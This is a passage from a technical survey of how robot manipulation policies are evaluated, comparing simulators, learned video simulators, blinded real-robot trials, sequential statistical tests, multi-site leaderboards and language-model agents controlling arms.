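Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) introduced SIMPLER, the framework behind the SimplerEnv benchmark, along with the MMRV measure. They looked for reasons why policies trained on real data would behave differently in a simulator. One reason is that simulated images look different from real ones, so they placed the simulated arm and objects in front of a photograph of the real background. Another is that the simulated joints respond differently to the same command, so they tuned the joints until the simulated arm closely followed recorded movements. With both corrections, they reported strong agreement between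 results in the simulator and on the real robots.

### Three simulators compared with one robot

Two years later, SIMPLER did poorly in a test by other researchers. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared it with two newer simulators, VLA-Arena (a benchmark with graded levels of difficulty) and REALM (which aims for realistic images and matched arm control). Five VLAs attempted nine tabletop tasks, including placing, rotating and opening things. The researchers varied the image (for example with blur or coloured light), the layout of objects, the wording of the instruction and the objects themselves. They ran 11,800 simulated rollouts and 1,115 real ones. The table gives the Pearson correlation for each kind of change, then the averages.

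| Simulator | Image | Layout | Wording | New objects | Average *r* | Average ρ | Average MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.09 | not available | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.128 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.24 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.060 |
| REALM | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.030 |

REALM has the best averages but isn't best at everything. VLA-Arena ranked the five policies in the correct order for reworded instructions, but its ranking for changed images had a Spearman correlation of zero with the real-world ranking. A developer's choice of simulator would therefore depend on whether they were more worried about unusual phrasing or about changes such as evening light.

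SIMPLER's developers had used other policies and tasks, so its low score doesn't contradict their results. The low score shows that a validation covers only the combination of simulator, policies and tasks tested. PolaRiS's developers also reported close agreement with real robots, but over the tasks for which Ranawaka and colleagues could compute a correlation, the correlation averaged about 0.3 for PolaRiS, compared with 0.91 for their own SimFoundry. Their test was harsh because they skipped the light training on simulated data that improves PolaRiS's agreement, and SimFoundry is a competing product.

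The three-simulator study ran only five real rollouts for each policy on each task under each kind of change. If three of the five succeed, the Wilson interval runs from 23% to 88%. Averaging over nine tasks gives 45 rollouts, which still leaves a margin of about 15 points either way near a 50% success rate. The real ranking of two policies is therefore reliable only if they differ by at least about 20 points. Some of the disagreement with the simulators may come from chance in the real trials, and the difference between 0.73 and 0.79 is too small to show which simulator is better. The researchers warn against reading their results as a definitive ranking.

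They also checked whether the simulators got the policies' weak points right. For each policy, they took its success rate *S* under each kind of change and calculated

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{S_{\max}-S}{S_{\max}-S_{\min}}$$

The least harmful change gets 0 and the most harmful gets 1. For example, if a policy succeeds 80% of the time with altered images, 70% with new wording, 60% with a new layout and 40% with new objects, its sensitivities are 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. These are the averages over the five policies:

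| Setting | Image | Wording | Layout | New objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| REALM | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.10 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| SIMPLER | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.67 | not available |

Unfamiliar objects hurt performance most on the real robot. REALM reproduced the real robot's order of difficulty, but VLA-Arena would have led a team to work on layouts instead, and SIMPLER would have given no warning about new objects. REALM's result depends partly on the researchers' correction to its layout test, which was to move the target object as well as changing the things around it. The original test changed only the surroundings, so a policy could pass by repeating a memorised movement, much as policies do on LIBERO.

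### Letting the policy practise in the simulator

A VLA trained on real images can fail in a simulator just because the images look slightly unfamiliar. To reduce this effect, the researchers recorded a few demonstrations of each task in REALM and briefly trained the policies on them. The average ρ rose from 0.70 to 0.875, and the average MMRV halved to 0.015. The average error between the simulated and real sensitivities fell from 0.110 to 0.041.

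The training was useful because it made the simulated scores more informative, but it didn't always raise success rates. On a cube-stacking task, some policies from the π family did worse than before.

Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, the ranking stayed reasonably good, but the policies' sensitivities to changes matched those on the real robot less well than with no extra training. The researchers think the policies had begun to memorise the simulated tasks, so that changes such as a reworded instruction no longer affected them. If so, the extra training introduced the same problem seen in LIBERO, which had previously been absent from this simulator.

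### Why simulated success can be too high or too low

For SO-101 Bench, the benchmark for a cheap 3D-printed arm, Hickok took five systems that had never seen data from the real setup and ran them on the physical arm. Most validations go the other way, running policies trained on real data in a simulator. Four of the systems were VLAs trained on simulated demonstrations. The fifth was an agent in which GPT-6.1 Sol, a language model from OpenAI, controlled the arm with help from one of the VLAs, Galaxea 0.5. Each system attempted the same 45 arrangements of objects in the simulated twin and on a real table, in a room absent from the training data.

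| System | Simulated | Real | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 84% | 64% | 20 |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 67% | 53% | 13 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% | 31 |
| π0.5 | 49% | 18% | 31 |
| MolmoAct2-SO101 | 24% | 16% | 9 |

The ranking is the same in both columns, so ρ is 1.00 and MMRV is 0. But π0.5 succeeded in 8 real episodes and MolmoAct2 in 7, so a different outcome in one episode could have tied them. When Hickok resampled the episodes to estimate the uncertainty, the interval for MMRV extended to 0.169.

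The simulator overstated every success rate, by 9 to 31 points. Subtracting a constant would not repair this. The average difference is 21 points, and taking that from each simulated score would predict 35% for GR00T N1.7, which actually managed 24%, and 4% for MolmoAct2, which managed 16%. Even the distances between policies are unreliable. In the twin GR00T N1.7 trails Galaxea 0.5 by 11 points, and on the table by 29. (A statistical method called SureSim corrects a simulated average with a small number of paired real rollouts.)

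Part of the cause was a plastic bin that weighs far less in reality than in the simulation. Two of the benchmark's five groups of tasks involve putting objects into the bin, and an episode fails if the bin moves more than half an inch. The arm pushed the lighter real bin out of place more easily. GR00T N1.7 put a single object in the bin in 9 of 9 simulated episodes but only 3 of 9 real ones. Hickok attributes most of the poor real results on these tasks to the difference in weight. Many of the larger objects had also been shrunk in the simulation, to between 0.7 and 0.9 of their real size.

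If a bin's weight is wrong in the simulator, running the simulator more often will never reveal the error. It is easy to correct once somebody has watched the real arm shove the bin across the table.

Other twins underestimate real success. Sato, Matsushima and colleagues (2026) built one for *DREAM*, a system that generates training data for a new workspace. They trained three kinds of policy on demonstrations by people operating the real arm, then tested them on two tasks, putting a block into a bowl and packing two pieces of fruit onto a plate. Simulated and real success had correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 on the two tasks, and MMRV was 0 on both. Simulated success was 7 to 14 points below real success, except for one policy that did equally badly in both settings. Each policy had only 15 trials per task, so these gaps amount to one or two trials. Their direction is consistent, but their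 size is uncertain, and three policies are few for a test of ranking.

SimFoundry offers a likely explanation for the difference in direction. Ranawaka and colleagues trained versions of π0.5 on either simulated or real demonstrations alone, then tested both kinds in simulation and in the real world.

| Task | Trained in simulation: simulated success | Trained in simulation: real success | Trained on the robot: simulated success | Trained on the robot: real success |
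|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack dishes | 88% | 96% | 64% | 100% |
| Put a marker in a drawer | 60% | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Put a cup in a bin with a lid | 48% | 20% | 4% | 48% |

On the two harder tasks, each version did better in the setting where its demonstrations came from. The policies in SO-101 Bench had learned in simulation, so the twin flattered them. The policies in DREAM had learned on the robot and found the twin unfamiliar. (Choosing which saved version of a policy to test by its simulated score, as Ranawaka and colleagues did, may also inflate the simulated rates a little.)

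In simulation, the version trained on simulated data wins the drawer task by 60% to 20%, but on the robot it loses by the same margin. A simulator can therefore rank policies well when they share a source of training data and still reverse the order of policies trained on data from different sources. None of the high correlations for SimFoundry, DREAM or SO-101 Bench covers a comparison across training sources.

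SimFoundry's simulated success rates are much closer to the real ones for general-purpose policies that had no extra training for the task. When five of these policies put a marker in a cup, the simulated rate was always within 8 percentage points of the real one. On clearing a table, however, SimFoundry overstated the success rates of three policies by 12 to 20 points.

The gap also depends on the task. On a different robot, one with two arms, a policy trained only in the twin succeeded at throwing away trash 97% of the time in simulation but never in reality. Adding nine varied copies of the objects to the training data raised the real rate to 28% but left the simulated rate at 97%, which was already too close to the maximum to show the improvement. In the same experiment, a policy that lifted a pot onto a stove did slightly better on the robot (91%) than in the twin (85%).

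### How accurate the copy has to be

Building a twin by hand takes time, so SimFoundry automates most of the work. Its software picks out each object in the video, generates a 3D model and works out the object's position. A vision-language model roughly estimates each object's mass and friction from the image, and a physics program then separates any objects that overlap. Reconstruction takes about five minutes of computing per object. Three more minutes of human adjustment make the shapes noticeably more accurate, but an operator can't tell from a video how much an object such as a bin weighs.

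Some twins model a scene's appearance in much more detail than its physics. DREAM represents the background as a Gaussian splat, a cloud of small coloured blobs that a program adjusts until they reproduce photographs of the room from any angle. The physics program simulates only the robot, the movable objects and a flat surface. This is efficient for picking up a block, but it would not work for a task in which the arm has to lean on a shelf that exists only in the picture.

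How well a simulator predicts real results appears to depend on how carefully the objects and scenery are reconstructed. Hickok cites *Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation* (Verma, Cilio and colleagues, 2026), which found a correlation between simulated and real results of 0.90 with carefully authored objects and scenery, and 0.51 with a default reconstruction. Both figures are rough because the study covered only ten combinations of conditions, but the difference is large.

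A result from the three-simulator study seems to suggest the opposite. One task was to put a banana in a box, and the simulators had different objects to grasp, which could have explained their disagreement. The researchers replaced the banana in REALM with corn, a courgette, a hot dog, a carrot and a cucumber, collecting a little training data for each. Success rates changed, but the policies' ranking did not. The researchers concluded that the quality of the whole simulator matters more than the exact object.

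The two findings are compatible. All five replacements are long objects that an arm grasps in much the same way, and the policies had been trained on each, so swapping one for another changes the difficulty for every policy. An object with the wrong weight or a badly fitted shape can hurt one policy more than another, as the bin did to GR00T N1.7, and that may also change the ranking.

### Whether the arm fails in the same way

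Hickok also compared the kinds of failure. He trained one copy of GR00T N1.6 on real demonstrations and another on simulated ones, tested the first on a real arm and the second in simulation, and matched 906 episodes by task and objects. The real arm succeeded in 61% of its episodes and the simulated one in 45%. For three tasks that involved placing or moving an object relative to others, he sorted the failures into wrong objects, failed grasps and bad placements.

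With familiar objects, most failures were bad placements (69% on the robot and 62% in the twin). With unfamiliar classes of object, most failures came from picking the wrong object or failing to grasp it (74% on the robot and 93% in the twin). The twin therefore correctly showed that choosing and grasping objects would become harder with unfamiliar classes.

The twin was much less useful for predicting single episodes. Both copies failed in 144 episodes, and the type of failure matched in 47% of these, compared with about 36% expected by chance. A close match was hardly possible, because the two copies had different training data and the starting positions were only similar. The three tasks also involve no bin, so the comparison did not cover the most instructive difference between the twin and the real table.

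A simulator can start from any state, which allows another kind of diagnosis. In SimFoundry's drawer task, the arm has to open a drawer, put a marker in and close it again. Policies trained on the real robot succeeded only 4%, 20% and 0% of the time in the twin. When Ranawaka and colleagues started the simulation with the drawer already open, the rates rose to 52%, 76% and 36%, close to the real robot's 48%, 60% and 32% for the whole task. The twin had apparently made opening the drawer too hard, which hid how well the policies could do the later steps. The closer agreement should be read with some caution, though, because the simulated rates cover only part of the task and the real rates cover all of it.

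### The language-model agent on SO-101 Bench

Unlike the VLAs, the best system on SO-101 Bench has a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, that uses the camera images to write short Python programs. The programs call tools that outline a named object, locate it in three dimensions and calculate the joint angles needed to reach it. For grasping, the program hands control to Galaxea 0.5. GPT-6.1 Sol then checks the result and directs the arm to carry the object to its destination.

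Over the full 916 simulated episodes, this agent scored 83.2%, compared with 60.8% for Galaxea 0.5 alone. It also succeeded in 75% of the tight-space tasks, which the learned policies mostly failed. Hickok used 60 of the episodes to find the source of the advantage. GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded in 35% when it could only command individual movements, 67% when it wrote programs, and 85% when it could also delegate grasping. Three other language models scored between 55% and 77% with that last setup.

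The agent's lead was smaller on the real arm, where it solved 29 of 45 episodes and Galaxea 0.5 solved 24. The agent solved ten episodes that Galaxea 0.5 failed, and Galaxea 0.5 solved five that the agent failed. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 30% of the time. None of the agent's 16 real failures involved the wrong object, so it did not fail by misunderstanding the instruction. In five failures the arm knocked the light bin, in three it disturbed another object, and in six it put the target in the wrong place, for instance on top of the object it should have been next to.

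Neither test counted the time the language model spent computing. The simulator pauses while the model computes, and the real arm holds still. An episode on the robot took a median of 197 seconds with the agent and 38 with Galaxea 0.5. The delay did no harm because nothing else on the table moves, but the scores don't measure how well the agent would handle a rolling ball or a person unwilling to wait.

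### Simulators learned from video

All the simulators described so far calculate physics from shapes, weights and friction. A learned video simulator, also called a world model, is instead a neural network trained on recordings of robots. It predicts the next camera image from the latest images and the robot's next action. To test a policy, the evaluator supplies one real starting image. The policy chooses an action, the network predicts the next image, and the policy uses that image to choose its next action.

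In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) describe a program that compresses each image into a small grid of numbers, predicts the next grid, and turns that back into an image. It runs at 15 images a second for more than ten minutes on one consumer graphics card, and they report that its results correlate strongly with real ones. Their tasks include routing a rope and sweeping up a pile of small objects, which are awkward for a conventional simulator because it needs an explicit model of how the rope bends or the pile collapses.

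The main difficulty is that errors accumulate. Each predicted image becomes part of the input for the next prediction, so a cup that looks slightly blurred after one second may have disappeared after ten. A network trained only on perfect recordings handles its own flawed images poorly. If it is trained only on its own images, the recorded action no longer fits the scene it has generated. The video then looks convincing but follows the robot's commands less closely, which is worse for a test than a blurry picture. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) mixes both kinds of training.

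Jeon and colleagues used their simulator to repeat a large real-world comparison from RoboArena, a leaderboard built from trials on real robots in many places. They started the simulator from the first camera images of RoboArena trials, ran eight policies for 30 simulated seconds at a time, and collected 4,186 videos. GPT-4o, an older vision-language model from OpenAI, scored each video from 0 to 5 for progress. The average scores correlated closely with the leaderboard (Pearson 0.989, Spearman 0.970). This took about 100 hours on a data-centre graphics processor.

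This is stronger evidence about ranking than most of the results above because it covers more policies and its scenes come from the leaderboard rather than the network's training data. The correlation was lower with fewer videos, so variety partly explains the success. But the exercise used progress scores rather than success rates, so it didn't test whether the simulator predicts how often a policy fails.

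The scores also depend on the judge. If an object vanishes from the video, an evaluator who marks only success or failure will blame the policy. Jeon and colleagues therefore told GPT-4o to look for faulty video in the wrist camera's view, judge progress from the two fixed views, and give credit for what the policy had achieved before the fault. Automatic judges make mistakes even with sound video. Li and colleagues cite a benchmark on which the best of thirteen such judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.77. This is the average of two shares, the successes it recognises (*s*) and the failures it recognises (*c*), and guessing gives 0.5. If a policy's true success rate is *p*, the judge will report

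$$sp + (1-c)(1-p) = (1-c) + (s+c-1)\,p$$

With a balanced accuracy of 0.77, *s* + *c* − 1 is 0.54, so a true gap of 40 points between two policies appears as about 22 points. The ranking stays the same if the judge has the same error rates for every policy, but a policy whose failures look like successes will rank higher than it should.

The simulated video itself can also wrongly show success. *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), cited by Hickok, found that released models often predict success for attempts that are known to have failed. For example, the gripper closes beside a cup, but the video shows the cup rising. One likely reason is that robot recordings contain far more successful grasps than near misses. Such a simulator may still rank policies correctly, but it will overstate their success rates and hide some of the failures a developer most needs to see.

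Failures that do appear in a video are easier to use, because researchers can check them on the robot. A team at Google DeepMind adapted the company's video generator Veo to test its Gemini Robotics policies (*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, 2025). The simulated results had a correlation of 0.86 with those on real arms. The team also edited the starting images to create risky scenes, looked for unsafe behaviour in the resulting videos, and reproduced some of it on the real robot. A search like this can establish that a policy is dangerous in a particular situation, but finding no failures doesn't establish that the policy is safe, because the video may have shown a success where the real arm would have failed.

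## Trials on real robots in the laboratory

In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) tested a policy that controlled a pair of robot arms folding a T-shirt. It succeeded in 13 of 20 rollouts before the laboratory was reorganised and in none of 8 afterwards. They used the same four starting arrangements both times, with five rollouts from each before the reorganisation and two from each after it.

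If nothing relevant had changed, the 28 rollouts would form one series with 13 successes and 15 failures, and the last 8 would be a random selection from it. The chance that such a selection contains only failures is

$$\frac{\binom{15}{8}}{\binom{28}{8}} = \frac{6{,}435}{3{,}108{,}105} \approx 0.002$$

or about one in 480. The individual arrangements make luck even less plausible. From two of them the policy had never failed in ten attempts, and it then failed four times out of four. Four failures among 14 rollouts would all come last by luck only once in 1,001 times.

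Tests on a real arm involve real friction and light, so they avoid the simulator's errors. But a laboratory is still a staged setting, and a change in the room can affect the results more than the choice of policy. The 95% interval for 13 out of 20 runs from 43% to 82%, so the first result gave no reason to expect a rate near zero. The researchers noticed the problem because they had kept the starting arrangements fixed. With new arrangements, they might have attributed the 8 failures to a run of difficult arrangements.

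Some starting arrangements are harder than others. In the original shirt trials, two policies succeeded every time from three of the five arrangements and mostly failed from a fourth. Overall, one scored 72% and the other 80%. A tester who happened to give one policy more of the easy arrangements could have reversed their ranking.

### Blind trials at the Toyota Research Institute

The Toyota Research Institute, where most of these researchers work, took precautions against such accidents in a much larger study. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) tests whether a policy learns a task better if it has first trained on many others. A large behavior model is a policy trained this way, in this case on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations. The team adapted the model to individual tasks and compared it with policies of the same design that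 were each trained on only one task.

The trials on real robots were grouped into bundles, each consisting of one starting arrangement and one rollout of each policy, in random order. The operator saw a picture of the intended scene laid over the live camera image and moved the objects until the two matched. The operator then ran a policy without knowing which one it was, and reset the scene for the next. Because each bundle included every policy, a gradual change in daylight affected them about equally. Most comparisons used 50 rollouts per policy, and the study included 1,800 real rollouts and more than 47,000 simulated ones.

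The operators also answered yes-or-no questions about each rollout, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple. The share of completed steps gave a partial score. Other staff later re-checked about 27% of nearly 2,700 real rollouts, some from earlier rounds of testing. They found a discrepancy of 2.31% in the success rate and 6.25% in the answers. A discrepancy of 2.31% is about one rollout in a test of 50, much less than the uncertainty from chance.

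Step-by-step records also show how a policy fails. When Kress-Gazit and colleagues had two policies put an energy bar on a tray, one succeeded in 13 of 20 trials and the other in 14. The first usually failed because it didn't grasp the bar or dropped it too early. The second picked up the bar every time, but in its six failures it put the bar somewhere else or moved away from the tray. The two policies would need different fixes, although their success rates are almost equal.

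To show the uncertainty in each success rate, the Toyota team used a Bayesian posterior, which assigns a probability to every possible true rate. They treated all rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely beforehand. After *k* successes in *n* rollouts, the probability of a true rate *p* is then proportional to

$$p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

and the average of this distribution is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). One of the single-task policies never managed to set a breakfast table. For 0 successes in 50, the posterior average is 1.9%, and there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below 5.7%.

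Each comparison between policies is another chance of a false positive, so the team used the Bonferroni correction. Three policies make three pairs, so the correction divides the permitted 5% risk of error by three, leaving 1.7% for each pair. The team applied it within each task but not across tasks. If the policies did not really differ on any of 16 independent tasks, the chance of at least one false positive could be as high as 1 − 0.95^16, or 56%. A win on a single task is therefore weak evidence, and the pooled results are stronger evidence.

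In the pooled results, the adapted model beat the single-task policies both in simulation and on the real robots. The table shows how often its lead was statistically significant in the individual comparisons.

| Setting | Comparisons the adapted model won |
|---|---|
| Real robot, tasks from the broad training | 2 of 3 |
| The same with unfamiliar objects or another robot station | 2 of 5 |
| Simulator, tasks from the broad training | 3 of 16 |
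| The same with changed lighting, colours and cameras | 10 of 16 |
| Real robot, new long tasks, by complete success | 2 of 5 |
| Real robot, new long tasks, by steps completed | 4 of 5 |

The model's advantage in simulation was clearest when conditions changed. The model also needed less data. On the breakfast-table task, a version adapted with 15% of the demonstrations did better than a single-task policy trained on all of them. But without adaptation, the model was never significantly better than the single-task policies on the real robots, and it was worse in three of eight comparisons.

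These findings concern how the policies rank against each other, since the success rates themselves depend on how the trials are set up. The team chose tasks hard enough to produce success rates near 50%, where differences are easiest to see, and notes that a wider or narrower range of starting positions would shift the rates. The stopping rule also matters. In one task, turning a mug upright, the policies did better on the real table than in simulation. The simulator stopped each rollout after a fixed time, while in the laboratory the operator decided when to stop. When the team cut the real rollouts to the same length, the real success rate was similarly low.

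After the evaluation, the team found that they had scaled some of the training data incorrectly. Repeating the trials on real robots would have cost too much, so they checked the effect of the error on a smaller set of simulated tasks. The error made little difference in normal conditions, but the corrected model did better when conditions changed.

### Stopping early

A tester comparing policies will want to stop if one is ahead after 15 rollouts, or run ten more if the result is unclear after 50. An ordinary significance test allows neither, because each extra check of the data raises the risk of finding a difference where none exists. With ten evenly spaced checks at the 5% level, that risk is about 19%.

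A sequential test accounts for the repeated checks in its calculation. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock et al., 2025) introduces one called STEP. The tester chooses an acceptable risk of error and a maximum number of rollouts. For every possible tally of successes, a program then works out whether to declare either policy better or continue testing. It spreads the risk over the whole trial, so the total stays within the chosen limit whenever the tester stops. If the policies are still too close at the maximum number of rollouts, the test ends without a decision. STEP needed up to 32% fewer rollouts than earlier sequential tests, with the largest reductions when the policies were closest in performance.

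STEP uses only success and failure. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) presents N-SCORE, a test that can usually distinguish two policies sooner because it can also use partial scores. It needed up to 70% fewer rollouts than tests of a fixed size and up to 50% fewer than the best sequential tests for success and failure, though a typical comparison may save less.

Tests like N-SCORE work like a series of bets. Suppose an old and a new policy each attempt a task once per round, and a tester who starts with a stake of 1 bets half the current stake on the new policy every round. The stake is multiplied by 1.5 if only the new policy succeeds and by 0.5 if only the old one does. Otherwise it stays the same. If the new policy is no better, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The tester can therefore check after every round and declare the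 new policy better as soon as the stake reaches 20, with at most a 5% risk of being wrong. Eight wins in a row are enough, because 1.5^8 is about 26.

### Adding simulated rollouts to real ones

Simulated rollouts can also reduce the number of real ones. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues proposed a method called SureSim in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025). It starts with pairs of rollouts, one real and one simulated, under the same conditions. The pairs show how far the simulator is off, and the method uses this to correct the average of many more simulated rollouts. In its simplest form, the estimate is

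$$\bar{y}_{\text{many}} + (\bar{x}_{\text{paired}} - \bar{y}_{\text{paired}})$$

where *x* stands for real results and *y* for simulated ones. Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of 10,000 simulated rollouts. In 50 pairs, it succeeds 60% of the time on the robot and 76% in simulation. The simulator is 16 points too generous, so the estimate is 64%.

The gain depends on whether real and simulated rollouts succeed and fail together. If *r* is their correlation from one rollout to the next, then with the best weighting and a very large number of simulated rollouts, the variance of the estimate shrinks to

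$$(1-r^2) \times \text{the variance from the real rollouts alone}$$

For 50 real rollouts and a success rate of 60%, the usual margin of error is about 14 points either way. Adding simulated results reduces it to 6 points if their correlation with the real results, *r*, is 0.9, but only to 13 if *r* is 0.3, and doesn't reduce it at all if *r* is 0. When *r* is 0, giving the simulated results full weight would increase the variance, doubling it if both sets of results vary equally.

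A simulator can make an estimate from real rollouts more precise only if it tends to fail from the same starting positions as the real robot. A high correlation across policies, the usual measure of a simulator's quality, doesn't guarantee this. A simulator could give every policy the right success rate, which would make it useful for ranking them, and still fail from different starting positions.

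### RoboArena and the value of many sites

More rollouts in one laboratory reveal little about how a policy would perform in another. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) therefore spread its trials over seven universities. All seven used the same type of arm on a movable table, but the evaluators chose their own rooms, objects and instructions.

For each comparison, a central server picks two policies at random and doesn't reveal their names. The evaluator sets up a scene, writes an instruction and runs both policies from closely matched starting positions. The evaluator then gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, says which was better and explains why. Conditions only have to match within a comparison, so universities don't need to build identical test scenes.

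The first round covered seven policies and 612 comparisons. After each comparison, the evaluators also ran the other five policies on the same task, giving 4,284 rollouts. Atreya and colleagues ranked the policies by average progress across all these rollouts and used this ranking as the reference. Rankings from the pairwise comparisons agreed with the reference better than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 rollouts per policy. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. But the reference came from the same scenes as the comparisons, which gave RoboArena an advantage over the fixed test.

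Varied sites also expose more kinds of failure. The policies coped fairly well with new rooms, lighting and camera angles, but they struggled with tools, cloth and precise placement. π0-FAST-DROID, the best of them, often froze after a failed attempt or held an object over its destination without letting go. It also moved when an evaluator told it to do nothing, a failure that a short list of pick-and-place tasks would probably have missed. But several things change from one scene to the next, so RoboArena is poorly suited to identifying which one caused a failure. Atreya and colleagues recommend smaller controlled tests for that.

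### When a leaderboard gets the order wrong

RoboArena's leaderboard uses a Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns the results of pairwise contests into a score for each competitor. If two policies have scores $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, the model's probability that evaluators prefer A is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_A-\theta_B)}}$$

The leaderboard version also allows ties. It always produces a complete ranking, even from very little data.

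*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) checked such rankings with a method that leaves two policies unranked until there is enough evidence to order them. With four policies and 1,200 rollouts, both the basic Bradley–Terry model and the leaderboard version ranked a policy called PG-Diff above π0-FAST. Using all the available rollouts, AnyRank found the opposite order at 90% confidence, so the models were probably wrong about this pair. Another version of the model misordered a different pair. Even with all the data on seven policies, AnyRank could not rank three of them relative to one another.

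Small samples are one reason for such errors. In a ranking of 15 policies, the leaderboard model ranked one fourth after only eight comparisons. But some errors would remain even with unlimited data. Suppose one policy completes a task 70% of the time and otherwise achieves nothing, while another always completes 80% or 90% of it. The steadier policy has the higher average, 85% against 70%, but the erratic one wins 70% of their direct comparisons, so the model would rank it higher, and more comparisons would only make that ranking more certain.

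Badithela and colleagues argue that contest-based scores suit sports such as football, where only wins and losses are visible, better than races, where a clock measures performance directly. People evaluating robots can also score progress directly. Atreya and colleagues value evaluators' preferences because they reflect things that progress scores leave out, such as hesitant movements. In 11% of their comparisons, evaluators preferred a policy whose progress score was equal to or lower than the other's. AnyRank's result for PG-Diff concerns average progress, so evaluators may still have preferred PG-Diff.

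AnyRank also needs fewer rollouts. Seven policies make 21 pairs, and under the Bonferroni correction each pair gets only 1/21 of the permitted risk of error. Once AnyRank has ranked a pair, it reassigns that pair's share to the remaining pairs, which then need less evidence to rank. It also runs more rollouts on the policies that are still hard to separate. For the four RoboArena policies, this roughly halved the number of rollouts needed for a full ranking.

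A simulator can help predict which pairs of policies will be easy to compare, but this saved few rollouts. On a towel-folding task, a video simulator whose results had a correlation of 0.89 with real ones cut the total from 204 rollouts to 195. For the seven RoboArena policies, simulated and real progress were highly correlated only because one policy did very poorly in both. Among the other six, the correlation was 0.05, and the simulator saved no rollouts.

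### Robots that run their own trials

Most of the remaining human effort goes into resetting scenes and recording results. The *AutoEval* station automates both jobs and runs around the clock with only about three human interventions a day. It judges success with a vision-language model, trained on about 1,000 pictures of successes and failures to answer a question such as whether the drawer is open. It resets the scene with a second policy, trained on about 100 demonstrations. Other programs keep the arm inside a safe area, restart failed motors and call a person if repeated resets don't work.

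Setting up a new task in AutoEval takes one to three hours of human work. Its results matched human-run evaluations more closely than the SIMPLER simulator's did, and its stations can test cloth, which is hard to simulate. However, the saving in human work depends on repeating a few tasks in a fixed scene, so AutoEval is much better at measuring a success rate precisely than at testing whether that rate holds elsewhere.

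An automatic station also depends on the accuracy of its judge. Even people can disagree about whether a robot has succeeded. Three members of the team behind the shirt-folding trials watched a robot pour ice into a sink and then tip the cup over on the table, and two called it a failure while the third called it a success. A written definition of success would have settled the matter. Automatic judges make many more mistakes than the Toyota operators appear to have made. On FailBench, the benchmark Li and colleagues cite, the best balanced accuracy was 0.77. If a judge recognised 77% of successes and 77% of failures, it would report a 90% success rate as about 72% and a 99% success rate as about 76%, so a tenfold reduction in failures would look like an improvement of about five percentage points. A judge trained for one drawer has an easier task, but its developers still have to measure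 its errors.

The same mistakes matter when a robot uses a judge to decide whether to try again. Cui, Rayyan and colleagues (2026), in *Contact-Anchored Policies*, tested a mobile robot on 25 unfamiliar objects, ten times each. It picked up the object in 83% of first attempts. When GPT-4o checked the result and allowed up to ten retries, the rate rose to 90%. Most of the remaining failures occurred because GPT-4o accepted a failed attempt as a success, so the robot stopped trying. If each retry was as likely to succeed as the first attempt, GPT-4o must have accepted roughly half of the failed attempts it checked.

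## Language models in control of robots

Cui and colleagues used a language model only to check the robot's work. Other developers used general-purpose language models, trained mainly on text, code and images, to choose the robot's actions.

One way a language model can control a robot is through tool calls. The model chooses one action at a time, such as "drive half a metre" or "take a photo", from a list and receives the result before choosing the next. SayCan, a Google system from 2022, used a list of skills the robot had already learned. According to Li and colleagues, the language model scored the written description of each skill, a learned function estimated whether the skill could succeed from the current state, and the robot carried out the skill with the best combined score.

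A language model can control a robot by writing programs or delegating movements to a VLA, and the leading agent on SO-101 Bench did both. A program runs without waiting for the model, and if it fails, the model can correct the faulty line. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can also specify the gripper's positions itself, but it has to pause for seconds at a time to think about the next movement, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*.

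How a model is connected to a robot can greatly affect how well it performs. Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly, but could complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller. In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong describes a Robocurve experiment in which Astra had to stand three bottles upright with real robot arms. It succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, with a median time of 16.6 minutes. When the researchers then let it adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once, it succeeded in 10 of 10, with a median of 4 minutes. If the change had made no difference, all five failures would fall in the same group of ten attempts only about one time in 30.

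### Why a good plan says little

Text-based planning tests grade a list of steps. To put a tomato in a closed fridge, a robot has to open the fridge, put the tomato in and close the door. A current language model can easily write that list, but the list doesn't include the handle's position to the nearest centimetre or instructions for what to do if the tomato rolls away.

A robot benchmark can reward general knowledge more than movement. GPT-6 Astra briefly led the RoboDojo leaderboard, ahead of specialised robot policies. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* examined the 42 simulated tasks behind the score and found that Astra did very well on tasks such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, but struggled with precise movements, where the best specialised policies were stronger. A couple more precision tasks might have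 changed the winner. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), an index of robot benchmarks, found that newer models made large gains on precision tasks between August and November 2026, after a year without measurable progress.

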